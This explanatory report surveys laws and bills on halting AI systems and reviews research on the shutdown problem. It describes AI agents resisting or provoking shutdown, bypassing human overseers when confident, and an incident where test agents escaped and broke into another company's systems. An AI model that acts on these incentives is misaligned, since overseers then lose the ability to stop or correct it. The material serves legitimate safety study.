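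A ban on drilling shows the harm an over-broad stop can do. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, new permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

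Abuse is harder to document than error. A government could use an order with secret reasons to punish a company that had offended it, and the company would struggle to prove that motive. Nothing on the public record shows that this happened to Anthropic, but outsiders can't rule it out if the government keeps its evidence secret. That is a good reason to require disclosure even when officials have acted properly.

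A temporary stop can also lead to lasting controls, a risk critics call lock-in. When Anthropic's models returned, the company promised the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but did so under protest. Both arrangements are voluntary, and in his AI order that June the president had expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval before release. But companies that have just seen a competitor lose its newest product may find it hard to refuse.

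Other fields limit emergency powers. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the site, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. The environmental regulator can issue its own order when going to court isn't practicable, but the order lasts at most 60 days. A temporary order of this kind suits AI better, because an agent can do great harm while lawyers prepare a case.

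But a time limit would not have been enough for Anthropic, because the export controls lasted 18 days and a 60-day order would have covered the whole suspension without any review. A fairer rule would let officials act at once on weak evidence, as the FAA did, but require them, within a few days, to give the company their evidence and the conditions for restarting. An independent body could then decide whether the stop should continue. This body would need to see more of the evidence than the public does, since some of it might have to stay secret to avoid helping attackers.

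## Check the design against the law

In December 2026, very little law would require the invoice company to adopt a stop rule like its own. The EU's AI Act requires in detail that some AI systems be stoppable, but companies do not have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, the best-known kill-switch measures are still bills or recommendations.

| Status | Rule | What it does about stopping |
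|---|---|---|
| In force | South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Officials can request an emergency shutdown |
| In force | Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Officials can require suspension after a serious incident |
| In force | EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| In force | California's SB 53 | Developers report serious incidents, but nobody gains a power to stop the model |
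| Adopted, from 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Adopted, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems need a stop function, and deployers must suspend risky ones |
| Proposed | AI Kill Switch Act, AI Emergency Button Act, Stop Rogue AI Act (US Congress) | Nothing unless Congress passes them |
| Recommended | California's report of November 2026 | Nothing unless the state legislates |
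| Vetoed | California's SB 1047 | Nothing |

### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider, which puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

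- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could comply without showing that anyone notices errors. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. Skitka and colleagues trained people about the bias, but the trainees still missed events that their computer aid didn't flag.

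Perez describes two further duties. The provider must assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation before it sells the system, and it must explain them to the deployer in the instructions for use. Before signing a contract, a buyer can therefore ask how the system stops. But no public authority has any power over the stop button.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If two people each independently catch 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, but if the second merely follows the first, they still catch only 60%. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum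 work, which are some of the most likely uses.

### When a deployer must suspend a system

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26(5). Suppose the invoice company buys a second agent to screen job applicants, a high-risk use. In 2028 its staff follow the instructions but notice that the agent rejects nearly everyone over 55. The company must stop using the agent and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the company identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

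Perez finds several weaknesses here. The deployer itself decides whether it has reason to suspect a risk. It monitors the system against the provider's instructions and has no independent way to find risks that the provider left out. Suspension also covers only the deployer's own use, so the same agent can go on rejecting older applicants for other employers until the provider or an authority acts.

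Under the AI Act, a provider generally has up to 15 days to report an incident, but ten after a death and two for certain incidents. The Act sets the order in which people are told about a problem, but it doesn't set the order in which they act or require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

The duties can also move to a company that is poorly placed to carry them out. If the invoice company put its own name on the screening agent or substantially modified it, the company would normally become the provider. The original provider would have to give the company information and reasonable technical access, but only to help it comply with the AI Act, not to help it stop the agent.

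None of this applies yet because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the screening agent.

The European Commission can already require providers to restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose models that agents run on. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invoice company could therefore lose its agent because of such an order, even though the agent itself is not high-risk.

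### Emergency shutdown in South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the Minister of Science and ICT may publish minimum protection measures, including ways to shut a system down in an emergency, and may recommend that companies adopt them. The head of any central government agency may then ask a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown "if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Whoever receives the request must comply unless they have good cause to refuse.

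Unlike the AI Act's suspension duty, this gives the decision to someone outside the company. But the minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function. An agency could therefore send a binding request to a company that cannot carry it out, and the company might argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that a power shared by every agency head, with nobody in the lead, would work in an emergency. The power would not cover the invoice agent's usual errors, because they cost money rather than endangering lives.

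South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system. The minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation. Its only mention of emergency shutdown is in a provision that funds research into how to do it.

Vietnam divides responsibilities more clearly. Since March 2026, developers and providers have had to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help resolve it. State agencies can require suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail first. Perez considers this division the most complete in any national law he examined.

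### Human judgement over autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, relies mainly on decisions made before a weapon is used. The January 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to activate the weapon and against which kind of target, so a person does not have to approve each shot.

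An autonomous weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The invoice agent's approval to pay 40 named invoices until Friday sets similar limits. Operators need clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field.

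The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover weapons as different as a missile defence system and an attack drone, but it gives outsiders little to measure compliance against. The directive is department policy rather than a statute, so the department can change it without Congress. A contractor should confirm which edition is current before designing to the 2023 text.

### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

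Seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks in Perez's survey contain a binding provision on stopping an AI system. He counts provisions that let a public authority order a halt, require a private party to carry one out, or require systems to be built so that they can be halted.

| Instrument | Who can or must act | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers, deployers, providers and authorities | The running system, or its sale |
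| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The company, at an agency head's request | The running system |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers and authorities | The running system, or its sale |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The company, on the minister's order | The company's supply of the system |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or the service |
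| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers and regulators | The service |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers and their licensees | A licensee's use of the system |

Only the first three provide a way to stop a system while it is running. California's law requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of finding out that the licensee has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. This law is unusual on the list because the requirement doesn't depend on danger.

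None of the seven instruments is complete. An agent's model and program often run on different companies' servers, yet no instrument provides for halting several parts at once or sets the order in which to halt them. Almost none specifies what to preserve when a system is halted. China's 2026 measures are a partial exception, because they require a provider that limits or stops a service over a major security threat to store the records. In their frameworks, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit to delaying or withholding development or deployment in certain circumstances, but none commits to keeping a released model stoppable.

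The count of seven in forty understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem, and another twelve are international instruments, technical standards and company commitments, most of which are not binding. If we count the chatbot laws as one and leave out those twelve, seven of the remaining sixteen national and regional instruments contain a binding requirement.

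Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the EU's trading rules. These rules are far more specific than Article 14 and provide for cancelling every unexecuted order at once. An agent in a regulated industry may be subject to stricter requirements than the survey suggests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US federal law contains no general power to stop a running AI system. President Trump's AI order of June 2026 sets up only voluntary early access to new models, and the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September recommends audits but doesn't mention shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would create such a power. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to do so.

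| Element | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required abilities | Stop the model producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
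| Incident reports | Within 15 days of learning of the incident |
| Emergency order | From the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Appeal | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due within five days; petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order |

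The computing threshold depends on market prices, so a developer can't escape it by using chips it bought cheaply. The revenue threshold counts only the previous calendar year, so a company that released its first model in March and earned $2 billion from it by December would not be covered until January. The Secretary could close such gaps when updating the definitions, which the bill requires every year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

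The law would not cover the invoice company, since it sells no AI. It would affect the company only if the government ordered its model provider to stop. The provider would then have to notify users "to the extent practicable", so the company might not be warned.

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

1. Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
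2. The system did something its developer or operator had not intended, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. Control was lost, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second threshold is high: at $2 million a day, the corrupted list of bank accounts would take 50 working days to reach it. The fourth is very low because it requires no damage. Read literally, it could cover an agent that gave away a games console to please a customer, if the agent ran on a covered model. The duty to act proportionately would then have to prevent an excessive response.

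The announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as stronger than its text. It lists throttling, or slowing a system down, among the abilities that developers would have to maintain. The bill itself only tells the Secretary to consider requiring throttling, as one of several graduated measures. The others are disabling one capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last would help the invoice company most, because its agent could keep working on an older model.

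An order would stay in force during an appeal, and the petition would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. A company that petitioned at the 48-hour deadline would wait up to a week for the official who issued the order to reconsider it, and would then have to go to court to get an independent decision. The bill sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting. It requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating data and to confirm that it has carried out the order, and officials must then verify that it has done so.

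Fines of this size would matter more to smaller companies. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. The Secretary could impose either fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing.

### An incident that began in a test

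The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Testers try to provoke concealment and resistance so that they can be fixed. If every case they provoked counted as an incident, a company that tested thoroughly would file the most reports and risk the most orders. But Lieu's office says the bill addresses an incident that began in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

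Two readings are plausible. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test, because the agents were still working on their assigned task. OpenAI would then have had no incident to report and the Secretary no power to act. The government could answer that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. What the agents did afterwards would probably count as loss of control.

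The second reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but it depends on the word "controlled," which the text applies only to red-teaming. A company could avoid that requirement by calling its exercise "other structured testing." Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone who has not agreed to the test.

California and New York use a narrower exclusion. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report a model that deceives them to subvert controls if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skills is not designed to elicit deception, so deception during such a test could still be reportable. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority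 within 24 hours, but neither law gives that authority power to stop the model.

In the sponsors' other example, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 because of an export-control order, which the government justified by citing a way around the model's safeguards. Nothing on the public record shows that the model had resisted shutdown, pursued its own goal or caused damage on the required scale. The Secretary probably could not have treated this as a covered incident either, and officials would again have had to rely on export controls.

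### Other proposals in Congress

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced models to install a kill switch, which the companies would control and the government could not press. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection blocks such a request, so the Senate did not vote on the bill itself that day.

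Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Thresholds like those in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most makers of such software. But doctors would still be affected if the software relied on a large model and the model's provider had to switch it off.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the proposal closest to the invoice company's daily work, because it concerns organisations that use agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, write guidance on finding every agent in a network, verifying who built and operates it, and monitoring it. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) adds that the standards would cover shutting down dangerous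 agents.

NIST would have a year after enactment to finish. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. The invoice company's action inventory would already cover part of what the bill calls for if it were machine-readable and up to date.

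Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would prohibit systems that can subvert shutdown commands, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* reports. It is much harder for a developer to prove that a system could never get round a shutdown switch than to demonstrate that the switch works.

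None of the federal proposals had become law by mid-November, when California's governor was still attacking Washington for its lack of AI rules. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Perez lists the United Kingdom among the countries that had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### California's veto and its new recommendations

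California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would do so and weigh the disruption to critical infrastructure. In certain circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would have needed a shutdown capability too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

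It was broader than the AI Kill Switch Act in one respect, because the federal bill does not mention training runs. But it gave no public official the power to order a stop, and it wouldn't have applied to derivatives that other people controlled.

Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the shutdown duty. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required developers to disclose information about their ability to shut a model down, but not to maintain that ability.

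Newsom has since changed his position. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations that would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, reports that the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

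The report is not binding. It covers only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". The effect of his promise will depend on details the recommendations leave to legislators, such as how a company could appeal.

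Another California bill, the PAUSE Act, would have set a clear condition for restarting a stopped system, which almost every other proposal lacks. The bill, which did not pass, concerned chatbots whose users show signs of a crisis. After a second credible sign within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the sign and decided what to do. However, the moderator would have worked for the company being restrained.

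### A checklist for the invoice company

The checklist assumes the company operates in both the EU and the United States. It helps find the relevant questions, and a lawyer should check the answers.

| Question | Answer in December 2026 | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent high-risk under the AI Act? | Probably not while it only pays suppliers | Check again whenever it gets a new task, such as rating staff |
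| Does it make automated decisions about people? | Possibly, if clerks nearly always follow its fraud scores for freelancers | Apply Article 22 of the GDPR now, since it is already in force |
| Is the company a deployer or a provider? | A deployer, which matters only for high-risk systems | Get legal advice before rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system |
| Who must help to stop the agent? | No AI law in Perez's survey obliges the companies behind it to cooperate | Put names, telephone numbers and response times in the contracts with the model provider, cloud company and bank |
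| Could a government order remove the model? | Yes, as the Fable 5 order showed | Keep two trained clerks and a tested alternative model ready |
| Would anyone have to warn the company first? | No general duty exists | Ask the model provider for notice by contract |
| Does it do business in South Korea or Vietnam? | If so, officials there may already have shutdown or suspension powers | Name the person who would receive and carry out an order |
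| What if it buys a high-risk agent, such as one that screens applicants? | The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 | Ask for the stop instructions before buying, and decide who would suspend it and notify the authorities |
| Which proposals could change these answers? | Bills in Congress and new bills in California | Have one named person check their status in January 2027 and every three months after that |

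## Ask whether the system has a reason to resist being stopped

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, but a button helps only if the system halts when someone presses it. Unlike an escalator, a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal might not halt, because stopping usually leaves the goal unfinished. Researchers began working out when this happens years before companies used AI agents.

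### Why this needs no wish to survive

Suppose the invoice agent earns one point for every invoice it pays and always picks the plan with the highest expected score. At 1 p.m. it has paid 500 of the day's 1,000 invoices. If it were stopped then, it would lose the chance to earn another 500 points, so a plan that keeps it running scores higher than one that doesn't, even though it earns no points for survival itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent would also favour plans that avoid a power cut or a failure at the bank, because either could stop it from paying invoices.

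A machine might resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to protect itself, so others' claims to the contrary were too optimistic. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro, who in 2008 described self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning a step towards almost any other goal.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. Suppose the company decides to reward only correct payments. The agent would then make fewer payments, which is a loss under the old score. An agent that maximises the old score therefore has a reason to prevent the change, even if it can work out that the company never meant to reward wrong payments.

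The argument applies only if the system plans ahead, has a goal that extends past the moment it would be stopped, and can take some action that affects whether it is stopped. Soares and colleagues accept that simple programs are easy to switch off, and that the problem appears only when a system is capable enough to consider such actions.

An agent can also have a reason to get itself stopped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, explains that if an agent scores zero after being stopped, it gains by preventing the stop when it expects a positive score from continuing, and by causing the stop when it expects a negative one. Suppose the company deducted 600 points for each wrong payment. If one payment in 500 were wrong, the average payment would be worth about −0.2 points, and the agent would score highest by getting itself switched off.

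### Agents that learn to avoid interruptions

An agent can learn to avoid a stop button without understanding what it is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, work outside earns 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted it to fetch boxes.

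The robot has treated the interruptions as part of the job. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it doesn't do this in the long run and instead ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. It then has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. This is a stronger requirement than interruptibility, which means only that people can reliably halt the system while it is running.

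Their method has two parts. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action, so that it looks like something the agent did rather than something that happened to it. The agent must then also learn in a way that ignores these forced actions. Two standard learning methods differ on exactly this point. Both estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next, reduced by a factor γ because it comes later:

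- Q-learning uses reward + γ × (value of the *best* next action).
- Sarsa uses reward + γ × (value of the next action the agent *actually took*).

Once the robot is outside, its best action is still to carry a box, worth 1 point, however often someone interrupts it. Q-learning therefore still favours going out. Sarsa includes the forced halts in its average, so it values going out at about 0.5 and keeps the robot indoors. Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change to Sarsa, so that after an interruption it updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

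The proof for Q-learning assumes a world with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in all of them. The button must also sometimes fail early on, because an agent that people always interrupt in the same place never learns what lies beyond it. The chance that a press works then rises towards 100%. Orseau and Armstrong extend their result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, which counts against the idea that every very intelligent agent must resist being stopped. For that agent, however, a press works only about 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. Those rates are too low for an emergency stop, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the chance can rise faster.

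They also assume that the designers have rewarded the right thing, and they are unsure whether every learning method can be fixed as easily as Sarsa. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classifies policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, as not safely interruptible without changes.

The invoice company could create the same bias if it retrained its agent on its own records. If the agent scores a point for each invoice paid the same day, and clerks hold every invoice it flags as suspicious, it could learn to flag fewer invoices because flags delay payment. The company could delete the held invoices from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

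An agent that acts as if no interruption will ever come also won't prepare for planned ones. If the company shuts the agent down at 2 a.m. every night for maintenance, the agent should finish recording its payments first. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that planned interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take a different approach, in which the agent allows itself to be stopped because it learns something from being stopped. They describe a game between a robot and a person. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know whether a certain action would help or harm her. It can act immediately without her consent, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

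Suppose the action is worth +60 or −40 to the person, with equal chance. Acting at once yields ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision yields ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 on average, because she allows the action when it is worth 60 and blocks it when it is worth −40. The robot therefore gains 20 on average by leaving the off-switch alone instead of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot always has an incentive to leave the off-switch alone if it is uncertain whether the action is good and the person always chooses correctly.

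People do make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting yields

½ × 60 × (1 − *e*) − ½ × 40 × *e* = 30 − 50*e*

This beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4. Beyond that point, the robot serves her better, by its own calculation, if it bypasses her. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a faultless person | Waiting for a person who errs | Waiting is better while |
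|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 30 | 30 − 50*e* | *e* is below 40% |
| 95% | 55 | 57 | 57 − 59*e* | *e* is below about 3.4% |
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 − 60*e* | never |

A robot that is certain of the payoff of an action gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide, and it loses something whenever the person might be wrong. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

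The invoice agent gets 499 payments in 500 right, so it would have reason to be confident. With the same payoffs and a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong payments and refuses 1% of correct ones, waiting for her prevents an average of 0.05 of harm per payment and loses 0.60 of benefit, so an agent that reasoned like the robot would bypass her. These payoffs are unrealistic, since a refused payment rarely loses all its value and a wrong one usually costs more. Still, the better an agent's record, the better its overseers must be before it has any reason of its own to wait for them.

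Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent with more uncertainty than the facts justify becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### What the game takes for granted

The robot has an incentive to leave the off switch alone only if the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If she pressed the button at random, the robot would learn nothing and would do at least as well by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that she must also be its only source of information, because otherwise the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out more by other means and then decide for itself.

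The largest assumption is that the robot aims at what benefits the person. Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't correct a mistake in how the designers defined the benefit. They imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction by whatever means work. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist being switched off, since that would end the drugging. Its uncertainty is about which drug to use, so it would treat a protest as irrelevant.

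Later work relaxes some of the game's other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon object that this analysis models an irrational person as someone who tries to make things worse for herself. In their version, the robot learns from the choices of a person with limited reasoning ability. They prove that it stays under her supervision only if it tracks its uncertainty about what she wants, instead of relying on a single best guess.

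They also find a problem in how developers collect preferences for training language models. Annotators usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when they can't compare them. An annotator may then choose one answer today and the other next week, which looks like an error. A system trained on such choices would underestimate people's judgement and have less reason to defer to them. Letting annotators answer "I can't compare these" would remove this source of apparent error.

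### Why a reward for obeying fails

It might seem simpler to pay the agent for shutting down. Soares and colleagues explain why this is difficult. They call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't act to prevent them. A corrigible system also doesn't deceive its programmers, and it repairs a broken safety measure or at least reports it. For the special case of a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

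- the agent shuts down when someone presses the button;
- it has no incentive to prevent the press;
- it has no incentive to cause the press;
- any agents it creates obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise it does its job as well as it can.

Suppose at 1 p.m. the invoice agent expects 500 points from the rest of the day's work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will stop it. The company gives it a fixed number of points for shutting down on command. The agent can give up 10 points' worth of work to influence the people around it, either to lower the chance of a stop to 10% or to raise it to 90%. The table gives its expected score.

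| What the agent does | Reward of 400 | Reward of 500 | Reward of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to people | 450 | **500** | 550 |
| Makes a stop less likely | **481** | 491 | 501 |
| Makes a stop more likely | 409 | 499 | **589** |

The agent gains by preventing a stop if the reward is too low, and by provoking one if it is too high, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to make people press the stop button. With these figures, the reward must lie between 477.5 and 502.5 points for the agent to do neither. A reward of 500 points is right at 1 p.m., but an hour later only 375 points' worth of work remains, so the same reward is far too high.

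Soares and colleagues therefore consider setting the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent would have earned by continuing, so that it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. The company would have to calculate that amount correctly at every moment, even though it may not fully understand the agent's prospects. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working or to report that it has broken.

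Another weakness of penalizing interference with the button, Soares and colleagues argue, is that the penalty leaves the agent's motive intact and only gives it a reason to look for forms of interference the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread, which nobody would do. In 2015, they knew of no solution that met all five requirements.

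### Thornley's three theorems

One could still hope that these failures come from badly chosen numbers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley closed off much of that hope in *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), which proves three theorems about agents in general. In decision theory, to say that an agent prefers one outcome to another means only that it tends to choose it. In plain words, the theorems say:

1. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press.
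2. An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now in order to influence the button for the sake of later results.

The third theorem implies that long-running tasks are the greater worry. An invoice agent that maximises its score for one day has at most 1,000 points to lose by being stopped. If it maximises its score over 250 working days, it has up to 250,000 to lose, so it could give up far more points to keep running.

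None of this requires a strange or hostile goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the first theorem, most of which require the agent to be consistent. Its preference between two outcomes doesn't depend on which other options are available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result, and mixing the same third possibility into two gambles doesn't reverse its preference between them. It also plans by reasoning backwards from its last decision. The theorem may not apply to an agent that breaks one of these rules, but such an agent may also make poor decisions.

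Thornley's solution is to drop a different assumption, completeness, which says that for any two outcomes, an agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. An invoice agent designed this way would prefer paying 500 invoices correctly before a 1 p.m. stop to paying 400. But it would have no preference between paying 500 by 1 p.m. and 1,000 by 5 p.m., so it would have no reason to give up anything to delay the stop.

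An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If the agent were exactly indifferent between those two days, one extra invoice in the longer day would make it prefer that day and give it a reason to avoid the stop. That is why the reward in the earlier table had to be almost exactly right. If the agent doesn't compare days of different length, even a hundred extra invoices would give it no reason to avoid the stop.

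Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to work well for as long as they run, but to choose more or less at random between short and long runs. A commercial agent would need to keep this lack of preference through every later round of training, including rounds that reward it for finishing long tasks. It would also face risks that affect both how long it runs and how well it works, so it would need a further rule for making decisions when it doesn't know how long it will run.

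### Giving the stop command absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues think Thornley's theorems left the problem without a definitive solution, and they propose a different solution. They first explain that an ordinary score fails because it simply adds points for the task to points for being switched off, so the agent gets the same points for shutting down whatever the person has said. The value of shutting down has to depend on whether she has told the agent to do it.

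Even then, a finite penalty for ignoring the command isn't enough. If the company deducts 400 points for carrying on after a stop, an agent with 500 points' worth of work left still gains 100 points by carrying on. The company could raise the penalty to 10,000, but a large enough task would outweigh that too. With ordinary scores, enough small gains always add up to more than any fixed loss. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property, and Benavoli and colleagues drop this property.

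They use a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the stop command and considers the invoices only if the options tie, so no number of invoices can make up for ignoring a stop.

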